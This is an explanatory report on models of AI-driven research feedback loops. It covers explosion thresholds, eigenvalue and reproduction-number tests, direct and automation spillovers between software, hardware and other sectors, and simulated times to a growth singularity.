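Cunningham and colleagues test for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop and then add up the loops. In their baseline model, algorithmic efficiency is the only technology that accumulates, and two loops start from it. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, with a strength of 1 − β. In the other, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. In Davidson and colleagues' notation, that loop has a strength of fλσ. Progress accelerates if

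(1 − β) + fλσ > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives r × f × σ > 1, which is Corollary 1 for a single sector, so the two tests are the same for one technology.

The two tests give different results when several technologies accumulate at once. Suppose two sectors each have an effect of 0.45 on themselves, and the product of the links between them is 0.20. Adding these three numbers gives 1.10, which suggests explosive growth, but Davidson and colleagues' eigenvalue test gives 0.90, which is below the threshold of 1. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues restrict their addition rule to models with a single accumulating quantity. They use the eigenvalue test when they add others, such as data and computing power for experiments.

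In that larger model, the eigenvalue condition reduces to a sum of three channels. The first is the loop from algorithms to capabilities and back, and the other two run through economic output, which pays for more computing power and data. As in Corollary 1, the channels can be added because every loop passes through one quantity, which in this model is AI capabilities.

The entries in Cunningham and colleagues' matrix also measure how much each quantity affects the speed at which others increase, while the links above measure the effect on the level a technology eventually reaches. If λ is 1 in both sectors of the pooling example, the largest eigenvalue of their kind of matrix is 1.03 instead of 1.1. The two eigenvalues are always on the same side of the threshold of 1, but their sizes are not directly comparable.

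Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how strong the software loop is today. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In their data, a 1% increase in computing power goes with about 0.065 more points on the index, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With r at about 1, the loop reaches the threshold if each additional point raises research productivity by about 15%.

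Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If the 16 points account for all of this gain, productivity rose by about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the effect per point to be rising, so an average over this period may understate its current strength.

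Their calculation leaves out other research sectors. A loop strength just under 0.6 in software would be about 0.44 short of the threshold. If r were 5 in hardware research, automating 9% of that research would close the gap. This is only an illustration, and it combines two figures that are probably both too high. But a software loop that looks well short of the threshold on its own may need only a little automation in hardware research to reach it.

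### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how many new infections each case of a disease causes. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the idea to AI research, with improvements in the place of infections:

reproduction number = gain × share that survives / hardening

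The gain measures how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. Only part of this gain remains after testing ideas, training a new model and putting it to use. Hardening is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so for a single technology, hardening equals β and the remaining gain corresponds to fλσ. The reproduction number is then fλσ/β, or r × f × σ.

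The share that survives is not a separate term in Davidson and colleagues' formula, but it is useful to consider because an AI system might propose thousands of good experiments while the laboratory has the staff or computing power to check only a few. Burtsev notes that the share can be high even with many people involved, provided they evaluate and use the results efficiently. It can also be low in a highly autonomous system if its results fail their tests.

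For several research groups, Burtsev divides the help each group gets from each of the others by the receiving group's hardening and puts the results in a matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the network's reproduction number. This is mathematically the same as Davidson and colleagues' test, with laboratories or countries instead of technologies. As with software and hardware, every group's own reproduction number can be below 1 while the network's is above 1.

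One of Burtsev's simulations compares three laboratories that are each below 1 and share their advances freely with three that share little, one of which starts exactly at 1. On a separate scale, where 1 is the limit of current research methods, the best of the sharing laboratories takes 2.8 years to go from 0.5 to 0.8. The best of the more closed laboratories takes 6.1 years, even though all three in that group put in 25% more research effort. Burtsev chose the strength of each link to illustrate the mechanism, so these times are not forecasts. He also assumes that what one laboratory discovers is useful to the others, but laboratories working on the same technology may often make the same discoveries independently. This is less of a concern between software and chips.

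A reproduction number above 1 in Burtsev's model can also be temporary, whereas a loop that passes the threshold in the simplest version of Davidson and colleagues' model stays above it, because r, f and σ are constant. Burtsev's number describes whether a small extra improvement grows or shrinks from the system's current position, so it can change as research advances. His model includes a limit to what current methods can achieve, and hardening rises without bound as AI approaches that limit. The reproduction number therefore eventually falls below 1 unless a breakthrough moves the limit.

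Temporary amplification can still speed progress. Without feedback, Burtsev's model takes 24 years to reach 0.5 on the capability scale and 96 years to reach 0.8. In a scenario where the reproduction number rises modestly above 1 and falls back well before the halfway mark, those times fall to 13 and 25 years. If the reproduction number stays below 1, feedback still shortens them to 21 and 74 years. Burtsev acknowledges that there are no direct estimates of the gain or the hardening rate he uses.

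### How long each round takes

None of these tests shows when an explosion would happen. Suppose λ is 1 in both sectors of the pooling example, so β is 1 in software and 0.2 in hardware. With the number of researchers and chips held constant, hardware quality initially grows at 30% a year and software quality at 28%. Growth is explosive because the sum is 1.1, but after ten years the hardware growth rate has risen only to 33%. That rate takes about 52 years to double from its starting value, and the model reaches infinity after about 103 years.

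If λ and β are both half as large, r and the sum stay the same, but the singularity comes after about 207 years instead. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth explodes, and their individual sizes determine how quickly. Since we can estimate only the ratio from historical data, even a good estimate of the sum may be little help in predicting whether an acceleration would take a few years or a few generations.

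In Davidson and colleagues' equations, improvements also start to feed back immediately, so a slightly better algorithm instantly makes AI researchers slightly more productive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this leaves out an important quantity, the time it takes to go around the loop, which he calls the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and the technology is still finite at the end of it, however large each gain was. To reach a singularity, the length of the rounds has to fall rapidly towards zero.

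Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when researchers can't make the rounds any shorter. He concludes that growth with a singularity is somewhat less likely than the usual equations suggest. This doesn't rule out dramatic growth. One of his examples is a technology whose growth rate rises with the logarithm of its level:

dA/dt = A × log A

If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after about 0.7 units of time, 10,000 after 1.4 and 100 million after 2.1. A grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. In models where each technology appears only as a power, constant inputs can't produce this kind of growth, only a singularity or growth that is at most exponential. Ord argues that his example looks like an unlikely special case only because economists have already assumed the power formula.

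Burtsev includes a fixed delay in his model and finds that it limits how fast amplification can be. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small extra improvement takes at least 3.6 years to double, no matter how fast the research becomes. More researchers or computing power can bring the loop closer to this limit, but to exceed it, laboratories have to shorten the delay or increase the reproduction number.

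Delays matter especially for loops that include chips. Suppose that in the pooling example a new chip takes three years to reach users and software responds to better chips instantly. Software's contribution of 0.5 is too small for it to accelerate alone, so it improves for a while after each new generation of chips and then stalls. Each three-year cycle multiplies a gain in hardware by 1.2, so the gain takes more than 11 years to double. If software's contribution were greater than 1, software could keep accelerating before the next chip arrived.

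## What spillovers that bypass AI add

Direct spillovers helped researchers long before AI did. For example, chipmakers print circuits with light, so a better lens can lead to a better chip. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) studies networks of such spillovers.

Davidson and colleagues set direct spillovers to zero in their baseline model, so one sector can speed up another only by improving AI. They note that direct spillovers, if they exist, add to automation spillovers. Including them creates feedback loops that could not arise through AI alone. It also raises doubts about the estimates of returns to research used in the explosion test.

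### How the two kinds of spillover combine

In the baseline model, sector j's technology, S_j, enters sector i's growth equation with the exponent f_i λ_i σ_j. A direct spillover gives S_j a second place in the equation, with an exponent of φ_ij. Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the two terms become

S_j^(φ_ij + f_i λ_i σ_j)

For example, chip designers may learn from new algorithms which calculations are most important for a chip to do quickly. Suppose that this gives software a φ of 0.1 in hardware research, that AI does 20% of hardware research, and that λ and σ are both 1. Doubling software then makes hardware research 7% faster directly and 15% faster through AI, or 23% faster in all.

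The direct part does not depend on automation. It was there before chip designers used AI, and it stays the same as AI takes over more of their work. The sending sector doesn't have to be relevant to AI either. (A sector's own discoveries can also lead directly to later ones, but β already includes this effect, so φ describes only the help between different sectors.)

Dividing φ by the receiving sector's β gives the long-run strength of the direct link, d:

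d_ij = φ_ij / β_i

A lasting 1% gain in technology j eventually raises technology i by d_ij percent directly and by r_i f_i σ_j percent through AI. The total strength of the link is the sum of these two effects.

A small φ can produce a strong link if returns diminish slowly in the receiving sector. Suppose β is 0.2 in hardware and software's φ there is 0.05. Doubling software makes hardware research only 3.5% faster. But d is 0.25, so hardware quality is eventually 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain is this large because hardware quality has to rise a lot before the research slows down again.

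### Loops that are partly direct

Going around a loop between two sectors multiplies the links in the two directions:

(d₁₂ + r₁f₁σ₂) × (d₂₁ + r₂f₂σ₁)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each way around the loop. A gain can travel directly both ways, through AI both ways, or directly one way and through AI the other, in either order. A direct spillover adds to the strength of its own link, but its contribution to the loop is multiplied by the total strength of the return link, which includes both the direct route and the route through AI.

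The explosion threshold for two sectors follows from the same algebra as before. The term for AI both ways again cancels, which leaves

r₁f₁σ₁ + r₂f₂σ₂ + d₁₂d₂₁ + d₁₂r₂f₂σ₁ + d₂₁r₁f₁σ₂ > 1

This extends Davidson and colleagues' test and is not one of their results. When both values of d are zero, it reduces to their Corollary 1.

Suppose that r is 1 in software and 5 in hardware, and that AI does 30% of software research and 10% of hardware research. Suppose also that σ is 1 in both sectors and that each direct link has a strength of 0.25.

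| Contribution | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Direct in both directions | 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Software to hardware directly, and back through AI | 0.25 × 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Hardware to software directly, and back through AI | 0.25 × 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Total | | 1.0625 |

Without the two mixed routes, the total would be only 0.8625. Growth is explosive in this example because gains can leave a sector by one kind of link and return by the other.

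The mixed routes matter so much because the gains would shrink from round to round with only AI links or only direct spillovers. A 1% gain in software leads to another 0.3% in software and 0.75% in hardware, for a total of 1.05%. A 1% gain in hardware leads to 0.55% in software and another 0.5% in hardware, also for a total of 1.05%. The combined gain therefore grows by 5% each round, wherever it started. Of the 1.05%, AI contributes 0.80% and direct spillovers contribute 0.25%, and each is less than the 1% needed to keep the gains from shrinking.

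The growth factor of 1.05 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. When all the links ran through AI, the growth factor equaled the total in the threshold formula. Now the two differ, but they always cross 1 together.

Some models of innovation networks put direct spillovers much closer to the threshold. Liu and Ma assume constant returns across the network. In the notation here, the direct links into each sector sum to exactly 1, and the largest eigenvalue is also 1. If a path of links also leads from every sector to every other, even a tiny automation spillover between sectors would make growth explosive.

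This result would be alarming if constant returns were realistic. With constant returns, a fixed number of researchers could keep every technology growing steadily, but the industries in Cunningham and colleagues' evidence have needed more and more research effort. Direct spillovers therefore probably don't close the whole gap to the threshold, though this evidence doesn't show how much of it remains.

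### Helping AI by helping chipmakers

A sector can now contribute to a feedback loop without improving AI directly, as in the earlier example of a new insulating material. If the material leads to better chips, the chips lead to better AI, and AI does part of materials research, then the material speeds up further materials research even though that sector's σ is zero.

To see how much the loop adds, suppose that AI quality rises by 1%. Materials technology eventually rises by r × f percent. The direct link passes a fraction d of this on to hardware, and hardware passes it on to AI quality in proportion to its own σ. If hardware and materials have no other direct links, materials research therefore adds

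r_materials × f_materials × d × σ_hardware

to the sum in Corollary 1. In effect, materials research has a relevance to AI of d × σ_hardware instead of zero.

Suppose that d is 0.25 and that, in materials research, r is 1 and AI does 20% of the work. If software and hardware contribute 0.80 through AI, as in the example above but with no direct links between them, materials research raises the total to 0.85. If AI did all of the materials research, the total would be 1.05, so automating a field that does not improve AI could push the whole network past the threshold.

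Drug discovery would have the same effect only if its discoveries helped chipmakers, software researchers or some other group whose work improves AI. Two fields with the same r, the same automation share and a σ of zero can therefore have very different effects on the rest of the network, depending on who uses their discoveries.

Liu and Ma similarly find that a planner who values long-term growth should direct more research spending to sectors that are central to the innovation network. This incentive is weaker in countries that receive more knowledge from abroad. The incentive to automate research may follow a similar pattern. A country that imports its chips will get better AI from foreign progress, whether or not its own materials researchers contribute to that progress.

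### Chains of weak links

Direct spillovers also allow chained loops in which no two sectors form a loop on their own. Suppose AI helps with research in chemistry but not in optics or chip design. Chemists find a better coating for mirrors, and optics researchers use it to improve the machines that print circuits. Chip researchers use the machines to develop better chips, which improve the AI the chemists use.

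Each of these sectors directly helps only the next. Better optics might help chip researchers, for example, but the resulting improvement in chips has to help chemistry before it can help optics researchers who use no AI.

The strength of the chain is the product of its three links. If r is 1 in chemistry and AI does half the research, the link from chips to chemistry is 0.5. With direct links of 0.4 from chemistry to optics and from optics to chips, the strength of the chain is 0.08. A 1% improvement in chips then adds another 0.08% after one trip around the chain and less than 0.01% after two.

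Long chains magnify the difference between weak and strong links, as the table shows for loops in which every link has the same strength.

| Strength of every link | Two sectors | Three sectors | Five sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 2.49 |

A single strong link can make up for weak ones, but it may have to be very strong. In the chemistry example, the link from optics to chips would have to exceed 5 for the chain to become explosive.

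If AI then automates some optics research, it creates a shorter loop in which better chips improve the AI that optics researchers use, and better optics directly help chip researchers. With r at 1 in optics, an automation share of 20% would make this two-sector loop as strong as the original chain, since 0.2 × 0.4 is also 0.08. Partial automation in a field close to chipmaking can therefore matter as much as far greater automation in a more distant field.

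*A Mean Field Game Model of Firm-Level Innovation* (Barker, Degond and colleagues, 2021) simulates how gains travel through such networks. Firms in the model become more productive by employing workers and learning from firms in linked sectors. The model doesn't include AI, so all the links are direct spillovers in the sense used here.

When a sector already received spillovers from one other sector, adding a two-step path made it more productive, but adding a second direct link instead had roughly ten times the effect. Three-step paths added less than two-step paths.

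Long paths can still matter when there are many of them. Barker and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of randomly generated networks with ten sectors and tried to predict each sector's average productivity. A formula that counted paths of every length had 20% less error than one that counted only links from immediate neighbours. A study of only a sector's immediate neighbours could therefore miss part of the help that sector receives.

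Barker and colleagues chose the strength of the links at random, so their simulations provide little evidence about the size of real spillovers. Their model also caps productivity, which rules out explosive growth. In one comparison, adding infinitely many longer paths to a network made the receiving sector slightly less productive. When they held demand conditions fixed, the extra paths raised productivity as expected. They could not explain the difference and did not rule out that it came from simplifications in the model.

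### Spillovers that r already includes

Direct spillovers add positive terms to the threshold formula, so they bring an explosion nearer if r stays the same. But estimates of r often come from past growth, which may already include help from other sectors, as with the semiconductor figure of 5. If so, adding a direct spillover to the model without lowering r counts that help twice.

The correction follows from the condition for balanced growth. If hardware research receives a direct spillover from software, hardware quality can grow steadily only when

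β × hardware growth = λ × effort growth + φ × software growth

Dividing by β gives

hardware growth = r × effort growth + d × software growth

Suppose that hardware quality has grown by 37% a year, hardware research effort by 7.4% and software by 110%. (These rates compound continuously, so 110% a year means that software triples.) Without a direct spillover, r in hardware is 37/7.4 = 5. If the direct link from software has a strength of 0.1, software accounts for 11 of the 37 percentage points. Hardware's r is then only

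(37 − 11) / 7.4 ≈ 3.5

Even a weak link from software to hardware makes a large difference because software has grown much faster than hardware research effort. If the link's strength were about 0.34, software alone would explain all of hardware's progress.

A similar but much smaller correction applies to software's r. If software research effort has also grown by 110% a year, r is 1 assuming no direct spillover from hardware. A link of 0.1 from hardware would account for 3.7 percentage points of software's growth and lower r to about 0.97.

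The table shows the total from the threshold formula with and without these corrections. Both direct links have the same strength, d, and σ is 1 in both sectors.

| AI's share of research | Correction to r | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 30%, hardware 10% | no | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Software 30%, hardware 10% | yes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Software 100%, hardware 5% | no | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.63 |
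| Software 100%, hardware 5% | yes | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| Software 90%, hardware 1% | no | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| Software 90%, hardware 1% | yes | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The first pair of rows uses the same automation shares as the example in which mixed routes made growth explosive. That example combined an r of 5 in hardware with direct links of 0.25. If that r came from the growth rates above, it is incompatible with those links. Hardware's r would be about 1.3, and the total would be 0.57, well below the threshold and lower than with no direct spillovers.

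With software fully automated and hardware 5% automated, the correction cancels most of the increase, so the total rises only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.27 when d is 0.1.

The difference arises because a direct link from software to hardware has two effects. It creates a mixed route that adds d × r × f to the total, using software's r and f. It also lowers hardware's r by d × 110/7.4, or about 15 × d, which reduces the total in proportion to hardware's automation share. With software's r close to 1, the link raises the total only if the automation share is at least 15 times as high in software as in hardware. In the three cases in the table, it is 3, 20 and 90 times as high.

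Spillovers from slower-growing fields cause less double counting. Suppose materials technology has grown by 3% a year and has a direct link of 0.25 to hardware. That link accounts for only 0.75 of hardware's 37 percentage points of annual growth, so hardware's r falls from 5 to 4.9. In the earlier materials example with 20% automation, the total falls from 0.85 to 0.84, still higher than the 0.80 without materials research. The correction is therefore much less likely to eliminate a contribution from materials than one from software.

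### Whether to count chips as research effort

Double counting can also arise from how research effort is defined. Faster chips let software researchers run more experiments, whether people or AI systems plan them. One could treat this as a direct spillover from hardware to software or count computing power as part of software research effort, but doing both would count the same effect twice.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as the average growth of three inputs, weighted by their shares of spending: human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Their data cover only the first two. Each year, total staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold and the total supply of chips about 3.3-fold. Researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models, by one estimate.

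As a rough illustration based on these figures, suppose that staff doubles every year and accounts for a third of spending, and that the rest pays for computing power that grows 3.3-fold a year. Research effort then grows about 2.8-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.1. If we counted only staff as research effort, r would be about 1.6, because we would be attributing the effect of the extra computing power to the researchers.

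Either value of r can work if the model counts computing power's contribution only once. An r of 1.6 already includes the effect of experiments that better chips made possible, so a model that adds a direct spillover for these experiments counts that effect twice. With an r of 1.1, the model has to include computing power somewhere else, or it will leave out part of hardware's contribution.

Computing power grows both because companies buy more chips and because each chip gets faster. Only the growth from faster chips is a spillover from research that improves hardware quality. A company that doubles its number of identical chips can run more experiments, but the chips themselves are no better. Counting all growth in computing power as a spillover would therefore overstate how much hardware research helps.

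All these corrections assume roughly balanced growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a reasonable benchmark for past algorithmic progress, which has been fairly steady, but they don't expect it to hold if AI progress accelerates. Growth would then depend on how far each sector had moved from its long-run path, so dividing one growth rate by another would no longer give r.

### When leaving out spillovers is misleading

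Davidson and colleagues warn that ignoring spillovers can make an explosive system look non-explosive. The mathematics supports this when the values of r are known, because adding a link and leaving everything else unchanged can raise the largest eigenvalue of the matrix but never lower it. A model without the link therefore cannot overstate the risk of an explosion.

The last two rows of the table show that their warning can also hold after correcting r. If AI does 90% of software research and 1% of hardware research, a model without direct spillovers gives a total of 0.95. With direct links of 0.25 and corrected values of r, the total is 1.11. Someone who ignored the links would wrongly conclude that growth could not become explosive.

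But when AI does 30% of software research and 10% of hardware research, ignoring direct spillovers overstates the total. The simpler model gives 0.80, while the corrected total with links of 0.25 is 0.57. Direct spillovers therefore bring an explosion nearer in one case and move it further away in the other, even though both cases have the same links and historical growth rates.

To choose between these possibilities, researchers would have to separate a sector's own returns from the help it received. Average growth rates can't do this, since many combinations of r and d fit them equally well. Periods in which software progress sped up but chip research effort did not would be more informative, because a delayed speedup in hardware progress would then suggest a spillover. Data from before chip designers used AI would help show how much of the spillover was direct.

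## Simulating an automation shock in a model economy

Davidson and colleagues put estimated values into a small version of their model to see how much automation would take an economy past the explosion threshold, and how soon a singularity would follow. The model economy has three research sectors (software, hardware quality and general research) and a fourth sector that produces goods and services. AI does part of the work in each. They set direct spillovers to zero, so one sector can help another only by improving AI or by making the economy rich enough to buy more chips.

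### The loop through output

Software and hardware quality again have a σ of 1. General research has a σ of 0, but it raises productivity, so the economy produces more with the same people and machines. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on chips, so when output rises, it buys more chips and can run more AI researchers. Some of these researchers work in general research, which raised output in the first place.

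Loops through output, like the earlier example of food, people and tractors, are much older than AI. According to Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. In the model economy, chips play the part that people played in the older loop.

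To find the combined strength of the loops, suppose AI labour rises by 1% in every sector and stays at the new level. As in Corollary 1, software eventually improves by f_S r_S percent and hardware quality by f_H r_H percent.

Output rises too. Labour, human and AI combined, has an exponent of 1 − α in the production of goods, where α is the share of income that goes to machines, buildings and other capital. If AI does a fraction f_Y of the labour, 1% more AI labour at first raises output by (1 − α) f_Y percent. Part of the extra output is invested in more capital, which raises output again. With α at 0.4, a 1% gain in output leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − α), or about 1.67%. The initial gain of (1 − α) f_Y percent from AI's work in goods production therefore eventually grows to f_Y percent.

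General research benefits from the same multiplier. It raises productivity by f_A r_A percent and output by f_A r_A/(1 − α) percent. (The subscript A stands for general research here, not for AI labour.)

The number of chips rises by the same percentage as output. AI labour is the product of chips, hardware quality and software, so the total that comes back to it is the sum of these percentages. Growth is explosive if

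f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1 − α) > 1

### How much automation the threshold requires

Davidson and colleagues use returns to research of 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, matching the 2020 estimates by Bloom and colleagues for semiconductors and the whole economy. For software they use about 1, the same value Cunningham and colleagues found in a rough calibration. The labour share, 1 − α, is 0.6. With these values, the model economy reaches the threshold at the following automation shares.

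| Where AI takes over work | Calculation | Automation share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 1 / (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 1 / (1 + 5) | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 / 1 | about 100% |

As in the two-sector example, automation adds most in hardware research. Each percentage point of automation in goods production adds as much to the total as one in software research, and each point in general research adds about half as much. If AI did no software or hardware research, it would have to do about 65% of goods production and about 65% of general research for growth to become explosive.

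Even so, the loop through output can determine whether the economy crosses the threshold when automation is spread evenly. At 15% automation in every sector, software and hardware contribute 0.90, and output contributes another 0.23 because a growing economy can buy more chips. Without the contribution from output, the economy would be below the threshold.

### How good are the estimates of r?

The value for software is very uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) tried two ways of measuring research effort. The first, counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, produced the values of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. All three central estimates are above 1, but the ranges around them also include values below 1.

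Paper counts miss ideas that come from other subfields. Many language models use "residual connections", for example, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. They put the growth rates, compounded continuously, at 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 for computing power, and gave computing power two thirds of the weight. Algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing output growth by input growth gives

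r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This method leaves out the academics whose ideas OpenAI used. Ho and Whitfill think academia's staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than AI companies', in which case including them would raise r. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have made that assumption false.

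Estimates from neighbouring fields vary at least as much. Forethought lists values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.4 for training image classifiers and 3.5 for general problem solvers. Its estimate for AI software is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's note relies partly on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, so its agreement with their later paper is not independent support.

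For hardware, Forethought starts from the same value of 5, but notes that this covers all the inputs to chip research. If human thinking makes up only 60% of them and equipment and materials make up the rest, an AI that replaced all the thinking would have an effect equivalent to an r of about 3. Forethought then doubles this because better chips also let companies train more capable models, and lowers the result to about 4 because the easiest improvements are running out. If other industries helped chip researchers, the starting value of 5 is also too high, because their help is counted twice.

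The table shows how the required automation shares change with the two most important estimates. The first row uses Davidson and colleagues' values, and the other rows are easiest to read in comparison with it.

| r in software | r in hardware | All four sectors | Software and hardware | Hardware only | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 5 | 13% | 16% | 20% | 83% |
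| 1.9 | 5 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 14% | 18% | 20% | impossible |
| 1 | 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% | 100% |

If automation advances equally in all sectors, r in software hardly matters. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.9 lowers the required level of automation only from 14% to 12%, while reducing r in hardware from 5 to 3 raises the requirement to 18%. But if AI mainly automates software research, r in software determines whether growth is explosive. With software fully automated and the other sectors at 5%, they contribute 0.33, so growth is explosive only if r in software is above 0.67.

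### Experiments need chips

Ho and Whitfill raise a more basic problem with the software estimates: experiments also need computing power. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort and its supply is fixed, AI can replace only the remaining third. That would in effect divide every estimate of r by three, putting them all below 1.

In the model economy, computing power grows as chips become better and more numerous. As a rough calculation of how much this helps, suppose that r in software is 1, that AI does all the thinking in software research, and that experiments gain nothing from better algorithms. A 1% rise in computing power then raises software by 1% at first. Better software speeds up research, and each gain leads to another a third as large, so software eventually rises by 1.5%. AI labour, which depends on both software and computing power, rises by 2.5%.

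With 5% automation in the other sectors, 2.5% more AI labour leads to only 0.82% more computing power. Each round of feedback is smaller than the last, so growth does not explode. For growth to explode, the other sectors would need an automation share of at least 6%. In Davidson and colleagues' version, where AI labour covers everything that software research needs, any share above zero would be enough.

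The assumption about experiments may be too pessimistic. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) observes that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. For language models, it estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every six months. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could then run more experiments each year, at least as long as results from small experiments carry over to large models.

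Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing their progress. They also want to know how often an algorithm that works in a small training run still works in a large one. They concede that such tests would be expensive, since only a few companies can afford a training run at the largest scale.

### What happens in the simulations

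Each simulation begins with an automation shock, in which AI's share of the work jumps to a new level and stays there. Davidson and colleagues match the starting conditions to recent trends in AI progress and then simulate the feedback loops. The totals in the table are calculated from the threshold formula.

| Automation shares after the shock | Total in the threshold formula | Time to the singularity |
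|---|---|---|
| Software 100%, other sectors 5% | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| Software 80%, other sectors 5% | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| All sectors 20% | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All sectors 15% | 1.13 | about 16 years |

(In the paper's text, the times for 15% and 20% are the other way round. The order here follows the note to the figure and fits the theory, since more automation in every sector should bring the singularity closer.)

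In the first simulation, people still do 95% of the work outside software. The 5% that AI does is enough to push the total over the threshold, because fully automated software research already contributes 1.

If AI does all of the software research but none in other sectors, those sectors do not accelerate. Software keeps improving, but chip designers, factories and drug laboratories have no AI workers that would benefit from it.

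Automating 20% of every sector gives the highest total, 1.51, but leads to a singularity three years later than automating all of software research and 5% of the rest. This is probably because software starts out improving faster than the other technologies. Most of the feedback goes through this fastest sector when AI does all the software research, while more of it has to go through hardware when automation is even.

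The dates depend on the starting growth rates. If every technology and the capital stock initially grew half as fast, each step would take twice as long and the singularity in the first simulation would come after about 12 years instead of six, but the threshold would not change.

Davidson and colleagues also keep each sector's share of resources fixed throughout, and the simulations use unrealistic investment rates. Because a fixed share of output immediately becomes new capital, the model economy can double its stock of chips within weeks as the singularity approaches, whereas real chip factories take years to build. The six-year figure is best understood as how fast the feedback loops could run without delays from construction or finance.

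### A model that chooses its own investment

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is a different model of the same transition. It calculates how much it would be worth investing in AI, rather than fixing the share of output that goes into it. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report a figure of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of the world's output. The largest plan they mention, OpenAI's Stargate data centre project, came to $500 billion.

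The model's figure is so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that value. The figure fell to about 15% of output when investors in the model were unsure whether AI could ever do more than 30% of tasks and AI developers kept only part of the value they created. That is still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho do not know exactly why the gap is so large. Companies may be investing too little, or they may know about obstacles the model leaves out.

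Growth in GATE exceeds 20% a year when AI can do 30% of all economically useful tasks, and 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho call growth above 30% "explosive", which is a much weaker condition than a singularity. An economy that grew by 31% a year forever would meet their definition without passing Davidson and colleagues' threshold.

The two models also leave out different things. GATE does not include general research that raises productivity, so it lacks one of the routes through output. It also rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, but it allows tasks that people still do to hold back the rest of the economy. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has taken over 40% of tasks, even with this obstacle and three others switched on: the two affecting investment and a rule that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks.

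Potlogea and Ho think some of GATE's results are far too fast, including 23% growth in 2027 under the standard settings. They see the model as a reason to doubt anyone who is very confident that explosive growth is impossible or certain.

### When tasks need each other

The most serious objection to the six-year result is to the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which a 1% increase in AI labour always raises research effort by f percent, whether there are a thousand AI researchers or a trillion. But a laboratory with unlimited data analysis and too few people to run the equipment would probably gain little from analysing its data even faster.

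Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, the elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its use of AI relative to people. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas formula. At 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Below 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarcest of them increasingly limit the speed of research.

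With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort is

L = 1 / (f²/A + (1 − f)²/H)

where A is AI labour, H is human labour, and each spreads evenly over its own tasks. As A grows, f²/A shrinks towards zero, and L approaches a ceiling of H/(1 − f)². AI's weight in research, meaning the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more AI labour, is f²/A divided by the sum of the two terms. The table works this out for a sector in which AI does half the tasks.

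| AI labour relative to human labour | AI's weight in research | Research effort (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.82 |
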